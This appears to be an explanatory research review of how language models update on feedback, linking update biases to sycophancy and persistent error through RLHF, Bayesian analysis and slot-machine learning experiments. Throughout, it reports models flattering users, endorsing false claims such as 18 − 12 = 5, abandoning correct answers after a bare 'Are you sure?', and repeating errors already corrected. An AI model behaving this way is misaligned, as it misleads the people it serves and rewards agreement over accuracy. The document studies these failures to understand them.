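# Biases in how AI systems update on feedback, and their part in sycophancy and persistent error

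## How AI models receive feedback and change in response

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on the context, which is the text the model is continuing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer a question instead of just continuing the document.

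Feedback is any signal about how good or correct an output was, such as a rating, a numerical reward, praise, criticism, an error message or a correction. In training, feedback changes the model's weights, and the change persists in every later conversation with every user. During a conversation, the weights stay fixed, and feedback affects the model only by becoming part of the text from which it computes its next answer. An update is the resulting change in an answer, in stated confidence or in the weights. A model has an update bias if its updates are systematically larger or smaller than the evidence warrants. Such biases are one proposed explanation for why AI systems flatter and give in to their users, and why they repeat mistakes that someone has already pointed out.

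### Feedback in training

Training starts with one task, predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but converses badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages of training that developers call post-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

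The first is fine-tuning on approved answers. Developers collect questions with good replies, written by people or existing models, and train the model to predict those replies token by token. This teaches the model the form of an answer, but because it provides only examples to copy, it gives no direct signal that some other answer would have been bad.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which is far easier than writing down what makes an answer good. Developers then train a reward model on these judgments. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, adapted to give any answer a single numerical score. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's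 weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

Suppose that a prompt contains a weak poem, and that one reply lists its faults while another calls it moving. If most raters prefer the compliment, the reward model will learn to score compliments highly, and reinforcement learning will make them more common. An algorithm that treated rewards and penalties evenly would still produce this flattery, because the feedback itself favoured it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) shows formally how optimization can amplify such a bias in the comparisons. The learning algorithm could also be at fault, if it changed the weights more in response to rewarded answers than to penalized ones, or the reverse. The finished model might behave identically in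 both cases, but better raters would fix the first problem and do little for the second.

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. In the newest kind of post-training, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on a check of the answer in a domain such as mathematics, where correctness can be determined without human preferences. Rewards can also come from ordinary users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal was one of several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were made together, it is impossible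 to tell from this episode how much the buttons contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

### Feedback in conversation

When a user types "that's wrong", the chat software adds the message to the end of the transcript and passes the whole transcript to the model, which uses all of it to compute its next answer. The model's weights do not change. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use the term in-context updating for revising an answer based on information that arrives this way. Such updating is usually desirable, since the context may supply a fact the model lacked or correct one that is out of date.

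A user's praise, doubt and correction all reach the model as ordinary sentences, but other feedback comes from software. Many models now work as agents, which means they issue commands to outside tools, such as a calendar or a code interpreter, and act on the results. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) describes the standard way of handling failed commands. If the agent writes a date in a format that the calendar rejects, for example, the surrounding program adds the failed command to the transcript word for word, followed by the error message, and asks the model to continue. The model's next command therefore depends on both the error message and the copied mistake.

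Developers can also put rewards in a model's prompt. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave models a numerical score after each response and included all the earlier responses and scores in the next prompt. The responses improved as the record grew, which looked like reinforcement learning without any change to the models' weights. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that across six models and four benchmarks, responses improved by almost the same amount when the scores were flipped, randomized or left out, or when the earlier attempts were shuffled or corrupted. The scores did have a small effect. Researchers who study updating therefore can't assume that a model that does better after feedback improved because of it.

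### Sycophancy and its kinds

Sycophancy is accommodating a user's beliefs or wishes at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In everyday English the word implies a motive, usually the hope of some favour. Researchers mostly use it to describe a pattern in a model's outputs, without implying a motive.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) includes a short exchange that shows two kinds of sycophancy. A user writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model replies that the user is brilliant and that 18 − 12 is indeed 5. The first part of the reply is sycophantic praise. The second is factual sycophancy, which means endorsing a false claim that the model would otherwise reject. Because a model that could not subtract might give the same reply out of ignorance, Vennemeyer and colleagues analysed only questions that the model answered correctly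 when the user offered no opinion. In a related behaviour, the model first gives the right answer, then drops it because the user objects without offering any evidence. This is among the behaviours that researchers test most often.

Models can overpraise users directly, for example by calling them brilliant, but *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's contribution, such as something they have made or written. Models can also be too approving of users' conduct. For example, someone describes a quarrel in which they behaved badly and asks whether they were in the right, and the model says that they were. Tests with ELEPHANT, a benchmark built from requests for personal advice, showed that models endorsed users' actions even where a community's consensus judged those actions wrong.

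Researchers disagree on whether sycophantic behaviours are all one phenomenon. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether they favour the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they do so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Open deference on checkable matters appeared in 44 of the papers, and open praise of the user's abilities or work in only 12. Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they differed widely over which behaviours count as sycophancy; the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean complete agreement. On average, they rated switching from a correct to an incorrect answer after pushback highest, unwarranted praise also high,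 and a deferential tone close to neutral.

Different definitions of sycophancy can produce opposite results. SycEval, a benchmark that challenges models with factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranked it the least. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in use, and no study that measured whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic.

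Evidence from inside the models also suggests that sycophantic agreement, praise and agreement with true claims work through separate mechanisms. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it agreed sycophantically with its activity when it did not, and took the average difference as a "direction" for that behaviour. They did the same for the other two behaviours. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement while the model was answering increased that behaviour and left the other two nearly unchanged. Each of the others could also be increased or reduced selectively. Most of this work used simple sums and one-line facts, with praise that the experimenters had inserted, although the separation also held in freer conversations of several turns. Separate mechanisms may not have separate origins, however. Raters who like compliments may well like agreement too, so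 a single bias in their comparisons could produce two distinct mechanisms.

A model that abandons a correct answer could be overreacting to feedback it received in the conversation. But a model that overpraises a poem in its first reply hasn't yet received any feedback in the conversation, so if biased updating explains this kind of sycophancy, the updating must have happened in training.

### Persistent error

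The opposite complaint is about persistent errors, which are mistakes that a model repeats or keeps after feedback that should have removed them. Suppose a user asks for 23 × 17 and the model answers 381. The user points out that 20 × 17 is 340 and 3 × 17 is 51, and asks the model to add them again. The model apologizes and thanks the user, but answers 381 again instead of the correct 391.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how fully models use feedback under favourable conditions. Whenever a model got a question wrong, a second model that had the correct answer explained the error without revealing the answer, and the first model tried again, up to ten times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models all improved, mostly in the first few rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they should have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions,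 they often returned to the same one or two wrong options, even though they could have found the right one by elimination.

The phrase "should have removed it" matters somewhat in the definition. A model told only that its answer is wrong still has many possible answers to choose from, and it may fail to find the right one because it lacks the ability. A repeated mistake also does not always mean that the model gave the criticism too little weight. In small models, Gumaan traced most of the tendency to repeat a failed command to the model copying the command's text from the transcript, and only a small part to the report of failure.

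### The hypothesis and the puzzle

The hypothesis connecting sycophancy and persistent error is that models respond too much to approval, too little to negative signals, or both. Since agreement earns approval, a model that responds too much to approval would flatter users and agree with them. Its mistakes would go uncorrected if it responded too little to negative signals.

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish et al., 2024) tested language models on three learning tasks from cognitive psychology, with the outcomes of earlier choices included in the prompt. The models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from outcomes that were worse. The effect reversed for feedback on options the model had not chosen, and it disappeared when the task did not present the outcomes as results of the model's own choices. The bias is therefore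 not a general tendency to ignore bad news.

The most common test of sycophancy raises a more serious difficulty for the hypothesis that sycophancy comes from giving negative signals too little weight. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 133 correctly at first but had only 67 right after the follow-up, because it dropped 72 correct answers and repaired 6 wrong ones. "Are you sure?" is a mildly negative signal that contains no evidence. A model that gave negative signals too little weight would have kept its answers. GPT-5.2 gave them far too much weight, and the result was a clear case of the sycophancy that the hypothesis was supposed to explain.

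The results also don't support the opposite hypothesis, that models exaggerate all criticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 131 correct answers to 49 after "You are wrong!", but had 132 after "Are you sure?". GPT-5.2 did worse after "Are you sure?" than after "You are wrong!", which led to a net loss of only 19 correct answers. If a model exaggerated all criticism, the stronger criticism should have done more damage. Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed after either challenge. The experiment had no neutral follow-up for comparison, so some of the changes may be ordinary instability, though chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for 72 correct answers lost and only 6 wrong ones corrected. These models date from late 2025, but Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, also gave up correct answers for a wrong one that the user endorsed.

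In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) also start from the observation that models can appear stubbornly overconfident in a first answer yet doubt it excessively once someone disagrees. They found both tendencies in the same models, so models cannot be divided into those that are stubborn and those that give in easily.

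One possible explanation separates feedback in training from feedback in conversation. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that raters may score a model higher when it apologizes and offers another answer than when it stands by its first. In that case, approval in training would have taught the model to overreact to disapproval in conversation. The first half of the hypothesis would then hold for the weights, while the second half would fail for the context. But this explanation requires only that raters prefer deference. The model could learn from their ratings without bias and still overreact to criticism, because the ratings rewarded it for doing so.

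A model can reasonably become less confident in its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", because people probably ask this more often about wrong answers than about right ones. How much less confident it should become depends on the size of that difference.

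## What an unbiased update would be, and the ways to depart from it

### Bayes' rule

Suppose that users type "Are you sure?" after 30% of a model's wrong answers and after 20% of its right ones. The question is then weak evidence that an answer is wrong, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the size of the update it warrants. The formula is simplest in odds. A model that is 80% sure of its answer puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the answer is right, and

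new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. Here it is 20/30, so the odds fall from 4 to about 2.7, and confidence falls from 80% to 73%, which means the model should keep its answer. Switching would make sense only if users asked the question more than four times as often after wrong answers as after right ones.

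Those percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain, so researchers often set the reliability of the feedback themselves. Kumaran and colleagues asked models questions with two options, such as which of two latitudes is that of a given city. They told the model which option another language model, the adviser, had picked and how often the adviser was right. The adviser was fictional, so they could set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

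Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The chance of the adviser disagreeing is 30% if the model's answer is right and 70% if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 3/7, so the odds that the model is right fall from 4 to 12/7, and its confidence falls to about 63%. If the adviser agrees, the ratio is 7/3 and confidence rises to about 90%. This assumes the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, both agreement and disagreement are weaker evidence.

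The adviser's agreement and disagreement are equally strong evidence, but disagreement lowers confidence by 17 percentage points while agreement raises it by only 10. Unequal changes in probability therefore do not prove bias. Measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), both changes have a size of 0.85.

The larger fall is also rarer. A model that is 80% sure should expect this adviser to agree 62% of the time, and over many questions the small rises and larger falls cancel out on average. An unbiased updater's expected change is zero, because if its confidence were expected to rise, it should already be higher. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle to test for bias without needing correct answers. If a model's initial confidence predicts the direction of its later changes, its updating is biased. However, a model that ignored all evidence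 would pass the test. Noise in the first measurement of confidence can also distort the result, because a reading that is too high makes the change after it look too low. *Martingale Score* found that models drifted further towards their initial leanings, whereas *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which corrects for the noise, found that models overreacted to new data.

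Some researchers compare rises and falls by dividing each change by the room available for it, but this overcorrects. In the example, the rise takes up 52% of the 20 points above the starting confidence and the fall 21% of the 80 points below, so an unbiased updater now seems to favour agreement. A gap in the same direction both in points and relative to the available room is stronger evidence of bias. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports such a gap in models' estimates of patients' risk. Strong evidence that a patient was getting worse moved the estimates 20 points further, on average, than matched evidence of improvement. Relative to the available room, it moved them further in 67% of comparisons and less far in 27%. The scale probably doesn't explain this gap, although the matched pieces of evidence may not have been equally informative.

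When the reliability of the evidence is unknown, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks the model for every probability that Bayes' rule requires and compares the model's revised estimate with the one the rule gives. This checks whether the model's estimates are consistent with one another, which they can be even if all of them are wrong.

A biased update can misweigh the evidence, the model's earlier confidence, or both. In log-odds, the general form is

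new log-odds = *w* × old log-odds + *v* × log of the likelihood ratio,

and an unbiased updater has *w* = *v* = 1. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured prior weights (*w*) between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. Suppose that *w* is 0.5 and *v* is 1. Disagreement from the 70% adviser now takes the model from 80% to 46%, so it abandons its answer, while agreement takes it only to 82%. The model looks hypersensitive to criticism and nearly immune to support, but it gives both exactly the right weight. Its error is to discount its own earlier confidence.

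### Four asymmetries

Valence asymmetry is learning at different rates from outcomes that are better and worse than expected. Researchers usually model it with one learning rate for positive prediction errors and another for negative ones, where the prediction error is the outcome received minus the outcome expected. Suppose a model reads a log of payouts from a slot machine that someone else is playing, and it expects 50 points. A payout of 70 would raise its estimate to 60, but a payout of 30 would lower it only to 45. The model made no choices in the game and all the payouts come from the same log, so the difference can't come from favoring its own choices or trusting one source more than another.

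Confirmation asymmetry is giving different weight to evidence for and against one's own earlier choice or answer. It often coincides with valence asymmetry, because a good outcome usually supports the choice that led to it, but the two differ when the model has made a pessimistic forecast. Suppose a model predicts that a project will miss its deadline, then receives two equally reliable reports, one of a delay and one of work finished early. If it gives more weight to the delay, it favors the evidence that supports its forecast, even though that evidence is the worse news. Schubert and colleagues found a preference for good news that reversed for rejected options. Confirmation asymmetry would explain the reversal, since a high payout from a rejected option is evidence against the model's choice.

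A model may also become more confident in an answer without new evidence, merely because its earlier answer is visible to it. This is choice-supportive bias. Kumaran and colleagues isolate it by hiding the model's first answer in some conditions and offering no advice. This experiment would be impossible with people, because they remember their answers.

Source asymmetry is weighting a claim differently depending on who makes it, by more than the sources' reliability warrants. Trusting a textbook more than a stranger is not an example, because the textbook is usually more reliable. Atwell and colleagues attribute the same opinion to the user in one prompt and to a person with a randomly chosen first name in another, with nothing to suggest that either knows more. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the named person with the user added 0.62 to the log-odds of the outcome that the opinion favoured,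 enough to raise an estimate of 50% to 65%. In GPT-4o mini, the replacement added less than 0.08, although the named person's opinion had itself added 0.32. GPT-4o mini therefore moved towards opinions almost regardless of whose they were, which may be a bias but shows little source asymmetry.

Training asymmetry means that rewarded and penalized outputs change the weights by unequal amounts. Suppose a developer has a model solve arithmetic problems, fine-tunes it on the solutions a calculator confirms, and discards the rest. Only the correct solutions change the weights. This training involves no user to defer to, and the finished model may still weigh praise and criticism evenly in conversation.

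### Biased feedback

These asymmetries are all in how the learner updates, but the feedback it receives can also be biased. Suppose that raters approve 70% of replies that agree with a mistaken user and 30% of replies that correct the user. Suppose also that the learner is even-handed, so that each approval makes that kind of reply more likely by one step and each disapproval makes it less likely by one step. A hundred agreeing replies then bring 70 steps up and 30 down, a net gain of 40, while a hundred corrections bring a net loss of 40. The model becomes sycophantic although it gives every rating the same weight. Agreement keeps gaining for as long as this training continues, so the model does not settle at agreeing 70% of the time.

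In another case, the raters favour accuracy, approving 70% of corrections and 30% of agreeing replies, but the developer fine-tunes the model only on approved replies, so disapproval has no direct effect. If the model starts by agreeing with mistaken users 90% of the time, a hundred replies yield 27 approved agreements and 7 approved corrections. A model that copies this mixture will agree 79% of the time, and further rounds will lower the figure again. At least in this simple case, unequal learning does not produce sycophancy when the raters favour accuracy. Someone who shows that a training method weighs rewards and penalties unequally therefore still has to show that the inequality favours agreement.

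### Hard cases

A model can react more to criticism than to praise without being biased, because criticism sometimes contains far more information. Suppose a user comments "nice work" on one program and "line 12 divides by zero when the list is empty" on another, and the model rewrites only the second. People often say "nice work" about programs with bugs, so the praise is almost as likely for a buggy program as for a sound one, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The remark about line 12 is easy to check, and few people would make it about a sound program.

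Human learners seem to make similar adjustments. *Learning to Trust* (2026) studied how people learn how far to rely on an AI's stated confidence. When the AI was overconfident, its mistakes were especially informative, and participants updated their general trust in it with a learning rate of 0.46 after a mistake and 0.29 after a success. When the AI was underconfident, the pattern reversed. Unequal learning rates can therefore reflect good learning, so an experimenter who wants to demonstrate a bias must first make the praise and criticism equally informative.

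The next case is a user who repeats the same objection five times. If the user is right 70% of the time, one disagreement should lower a model's confidence in its answer from 80% to 63%. Disagreement from five independent, equally reliable people should lower it to about 5%, but one person's five repetitions should not be counted as five independent opinions. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates that three matching reports from one source count as three independent reports if the source's errors are independent each time, as 1.7 or 1.3 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and as one if the reports are copies.

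Always ignoring repetition would also be a bias, because a user who repeats a claim may have checked it again. Shao and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source only once. Both models complied almost perfectly, and when the reports were independent, their answers were further from the correct probability than without the instruction.

Mere repetition sways many models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting claims about fictional people, places and products. The models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media users, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Kawada and Kellis, however, found that the combined effect of successive messages was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

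Tests that count how many rounds of disagreement a model withstands need similar care in interpretation. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct held its side of a debate for an average of 0.83 turns out of five, and the 72B version for 4.90. Whether a model is wrong to give way on the fourth turn depends on whether the user has offered any new evidence or argument since the first.

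Finally, a well-supported update can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the model is only 60% sure when the 70% adviser disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 39%, so it should switch. In 39% of such cases, though, its first answer was right and switching introduces an error. Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be judged by the support available when the model answers. The correct answer isn't available to the model at that point, so it can't follow a rule that depends on it. By the same standard, a model that changes its answer because of a bare assertion has made an unwarranted update, even if the assertion is true. Similarly, Atwell and colleagues found that when models had moved too little in response to evidence, deferring to a user who leaned the same way as the evidence often happened to bring them closer to the estimate that Bayes' rule required.

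A test that counts every switch from right to wrong as sycophancy will therefore penalize some sound updating, unless the challenges contain no evidence. But the evidence available to a model includes whatever it can work out. Kawada and Kellis gave models proposed solutions to logic problems. Models that correctly rejected a solution when asked to check it still adopted the same solution in 93 to 100% of trials when it was presented as outside evidence. Those updates were unwarranted, because the models could have detected the error before they answered.

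### Estimating the weights on good and bad news

Separating these possibilities in data takes some care, because several biases can produce the same final estimate. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026) did so in a laboratory experiment with 88 people. In each of 30 tasks, a computer picked one of 99 urns of red and blue balls, which ranged from 1% to 99% red. Participants saw one to three draws, then estimated the percentage of red balls and reported how uncertain they were. They then saw three, five or seven more draws and reported both again. In half of the tasks, participants earned a cent for every red ball in the urn, so a red draw was good news and a blue draw was bad news. In the other half, the colours had no value.

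An estimate and its uncertainty can be represented by two running counts, one for red and one for blue. Someone who starts with no idea of the proportions has counts of 1 and 1, and an unbiased person adds 1 to the matching count after every draw. After three red draws and two blue, the counts are 4 and 3, which gives an estimate of 57% red. Gonzalez-Fernandez's model instead adds α for a red ball and β for a blue one, with both weights fitted to the participants' reports. If α is 1.5 and β is 0.5, the same draws give counts of 5.5 and 2, and the estimate is 73%. If red draws gain weight relative to blue ones when red balls are worth money, the participant is overweighting good news. If the gap between the weights is the same in the tasks without money, the participant is weighting the colours unequally for some other reason.

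The full model also has terms for the weight on earlier beliefs, for evidence that confirms them, and for streaks of one colour. Leaving terms out changes which biases people appear to have. When Gonzalez-Fernandez added another family of biases to a simpler model, 29% of the findings of optimism, 26% of the findings of pessimism and 33% of the findings that someone overweighted evidence in general disappeared. When the added terms were those for streaks, 52% of the findings of general overweighting disappeared. Averages were misleading too. The equations for the two counts explained less than 1% of the variation when fitted to everyone together, but about two thirds, on average, when fitted to each person separately, probably because different people's biases cancelled out. Pooling the results of several language models could hide their biases in the same way.

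Fitting a model with two learning rates can also make an unbiased learner look biased. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated an ideal Bayesian learner that chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, then fitted the model to its choices. The fitted rates were higher for good news about the chosen option and for bad news about the other, although the learner had neither bias. An ideal learner changes its estimates less as it gains experience, so it switches options less often. Biased learning rates also reduce switching, so if the model's rates cannot shrink over time, the fit can reproduce the reduction only through biased rates.

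### The argument from biased updating to sycophancy

An explanation of sycophancy by biased updating has four premises, and all of them must hold for the same asymmetry.

1. The asymmetry exists. The model's updates must differ from what the evidence warrants. Unequal changes in probability are not enough, and neither are unequal learning rates.
2. It has the right direction. Too much weight on evidence for one's own answer makes a model stubborn, which could explain persistent error but not giving way to users. To explain unsupported yielding, a model must give too much weight to disagreement or to the user's word.
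3. It operates where sycophancy arises. Flattery in a first reply, for instance, would need a training asymmetry, and one that made flattery more common than even-handed learning from the same ratings would have done.
4. Removing it reduces sycophancy. The feedback has to stay the same in such a test, because better raters would also help an even-handed learner. The model must also remain responsive to good evidence, since one that never updated would never yield.

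Atwell and colleagues tried to stop Llama 3.2 1B from giving a user's opinion more weight than another person's. They fine-tuned it on those of its own estimates that came closest to Bayes' rule, with the same target whether the prompt contained no opinion, a named person's opinion or the user's. Afterwards, the model shifted only 0.12 further in log-odds towards a user's opinion than towards a named person's, down from 1.16. But this was largely because it had started deferring to the named person too. Its shift towards that person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total effect of a user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. When the researchers asked for each estimate five times instead of once, the total effect of a user's opinion rose after fine-tuning, from 0.51 to 0.77.

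## Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones

People who choose between slot machines in a laboratory often learn more from wins than from losses, and Schubert and colleagues found the same tendency in language models. Researchers infer learning rates by writing down a rule for how a player might learn, then looking for the rates that make the player's recorded choices most probable. Such findings therefore depend on the rule being roughly right.

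### A rule with two learning rates

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals come to expect a reward. The learner keeps an estimate, *V*, of what an option is worth. After each outcome, *r*, it moves the estimate part of the way towards that outcome:

new *V* = *V* + α × (*r* − *V*).

The difference *r* − *V* is the prediction error, and the learning rate α is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects. Suppose a machine pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A learner that values it at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.2 will value it at 0.6 after a win and at 0.4 after a loss.

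To allow for valence asymmetry, researchers give the rule two learning rates, α⁺ for outcomes that are better than expected and α⁻ for outcomes that are worse. Another formula makes the learner more likely to choose the option with the higher estimate, and a number called the inverse temperature sets how consistently the learner chooses that option.

With unequal rates, the estimate no longer settles at the machine's true rate of payment. If the machine wins with probability *p*, a win raises the estimate by α⁺(1 − *V*) and a loss lowers it by α⁻*V*. The average change is zero when

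*p*α⁺(1 − *V*) = (1 − *p*)α⁻*V*,

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = *p*α⁺ / (*p*α⁺ + (1 − *p*)α⁻).

If the two rates are equal, they cancel and *V* equals *p*. If they differ, the learner in effect multiplies the odds of winning by α⁺/α⁻.

For Claude 1.2, an early Anthropic model, Schubert and colleagues found average learning rates of 0.86 for α⁺ and 0.08 for α⁻, a ratio of almost 11. With these rates, the estimate would average 0.78 for a machine that pays 25% of the time and 0.97 for one that pays 75% of the time. In an earlier preprint, they called the model Claude v1.3 and gave rates of 0.87 and 0.10, which would make the two averages 0.74 and 0.96.

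A learner that kept playing both machines would still usually rank them correctly, but it may stop playing one of them. Suppose the learner values both machines at 0.5, always plays the one it values more, and happens to win on its first try at the 25% machine. Its estimate for that machine jumps to 0.93. Each loss then lowers the estimate by only 8%, so the learner needs eight losses in a row before it tries the other machine. The chance that the next eight plays all lose is only 10%, and any win along the way pushes the estimate back up. Meanwhile, the estimate for the 75% machine stays at 0.5 because the learner isn't playing it. If both learning rates were 0.3, the first win would raise the estimate to 0.65 and a single loss would lower it to 0.46, so the learner would switch.

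### The asymmetry in people

Lefebvre and colleagues reported in 2017 that people learn faster from outcomes that are better than expected than from those that are worse. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, reviewed estimates of this asymmetry and found that it generally appears across settings and species. They argue that it makes learners too optimistic about their chances of choosing correctly and about the rewards they will get.

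People seem to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones only when they made the choice themselves. In *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, Chambon and colleagues report four experiments in which people sometimes chose freely and sometimes had to take an option the experimenters picked. The bias appeared only for free choices. It was the same whether rewards were common or rare, and whether participants chose by acting or by holding back. If people simply learned more from good outcomes in general, the bias should have appeared for imposed options too.

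### Claude at the slot machines

Schubert and colleagues took their tasks from these experiments with people. They told Claude to win as much money as it could in 96 visits to four casinos, 24 to each. Each casino had two slot machines, and a win paid 50 cents and a loss paid nothing. In one casino both machines paid 25% of the time, in another both paid 75%, and in each of the other two, one machine paid 25% and the other 75%. In each prompt, the researchers listed the result of every earlier play, such as "Machine B in Casino 4 delivered 0.5 dollars", and asked which machine to play next. Claude answered with a letter, and a program added the result to the list.

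Schubert and colleagues ran the task 50 times and fitted the one-rate and two-rate rules to each run. After they penalized the two-rate rule for its extra parameter, it had an average probability of 0.94 of being the better description. Claude did learn something, since the average amount it lost by not choosing the best machine fell from 9 cents on the first visit to 5 cents on the last. People improved by a similar amount on the same task, and their learning rates had a similar but smaller gap. The gap in Claude's rates persisted when the casinos had three or four machines, and when a loss cost money instead of paying nothing.

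In another task, the prompt also gave the result the other machine would have produced, such as "on Machine E you would have earned -1.0 point". Claude again learned more from good results than from bad ones on the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad results on the other machine. Schubert and colleagues then merged the four learning rates into two, one for results that supported the choice and one for results that counted against it. This simpler rule described the choices better, with an average probability of 0.93. The apparent preference for good news in the first task was therefore probably confirmation asymmetry, since a win there always supported Claude's choice.

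The last task mixed Claude's own plays with plays by "someone else", and listed the results of both. For Claude's own plays, the fitted learning rates were 0.36 for good results (α⁺) and 0.08 for bad ones. For the other player's plays, a rule with a single rate did better than one with two, though less decisively than before (an average probability of 0.78). The fall in α⁺ from 0.86 to 0.36 suggests that these rates depend on the task and are not fixed properties of the model.

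These results come from an old model, but Schubert and colleagues repeated the first task with seven others, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and four versions of Meta's Llama 2, and found a significant gap between the rates in each. The Llama models were a base model and a version trained as a chatbot at each of two sizes, 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The gap was 0.21 larger in the chatbots than in the base models, and about 0.27 smaller in the 70-billion-parameter models than in the 7-billion ones. Schubert and colleagues attribute the first difference to RLHF, but the chatbots had also been fine-tuned on approved answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

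### Praise as a win and criticism as a loss

None of these experiments measured sycophancy. The only feedback was money, and there was no user to please. The results bear on sycophancy only if a model treats praise in a conversation like a win and criticism like a loss.

Suppose this asymmetry carries over to conversation, with Claude's rates from the first task. A model that compliments a user's poem and is warmly thanked would go on complimenting later poems, even if the user repeatedly asked for something more critical. A model that criticized the poem and received the same thanks would likewise go on criticizing. The asymmetry entrenches whatever behavior earned approval early in the conversation, so it produces flattery only if the user first approved of flattery.

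Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones should make a model less likely to give in to pushback, since a learner that lowers its estimate by only 8% after a bad result has little reason to change its answer. The asymmetry fits persistent error better, because a model that barely learns from failure will repeat what failed, although a model can also repeat failed actions for other reasons.

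### Whether unequal learning is a mistake

Unequal learning rates distort a learner's estimates, but distorted estimates can still lead to choices that win money in a casino. Earlier simulations, which Schubert and colleagues cite, found that optimistic learning earns the most when rewards are rare and pessimistic learning earns the most when they are common. The formula for the settled value shows why. With Claude's rates of 0.36 and 0.08 from the last task, the estimates for two machines that pay 10% and 40% of the time settle at 0.33 and 0.75. Optimism widens the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.42, which makes the better machine easier to pick. For two machines that pay 60% and 90% of the time, the estimates settle at 0.87 and 0.98, and the gap shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.1.

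To find out whether good players generally learn this way, Schubert and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch on the casino tasks. For each training game, they drew new winning probabilities uniformly from 0 to 1, and after the game they adjusted the networks' weights to increase the winnings. They then froze the weights, so that the networks, like Claude, could learn about new machines only from the record of play. Earlier theoretical work had shown that such training leads to nearly optimal strategies. The networks won more than Claude or people did, and their choices showed all three patterns: optimism about chosen machines, pessimism about rejected ones, and neither bias about someone else's plays. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry may be a rational response to the task.

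Godara found in simulations that fitting constant learning rates to an ideal learner that starts with no idea of a machine's payout makes it look biased. Such a learner has the same rate for wins and losses, but that rate is 1/(*n* + 3) after *n* plays, so it falls from 1/3 on the first play to 1/27 after 24 plays. If the trained networks were close to ideal, their apparent optimism could have come from the fitting, and so could some of Claude's.

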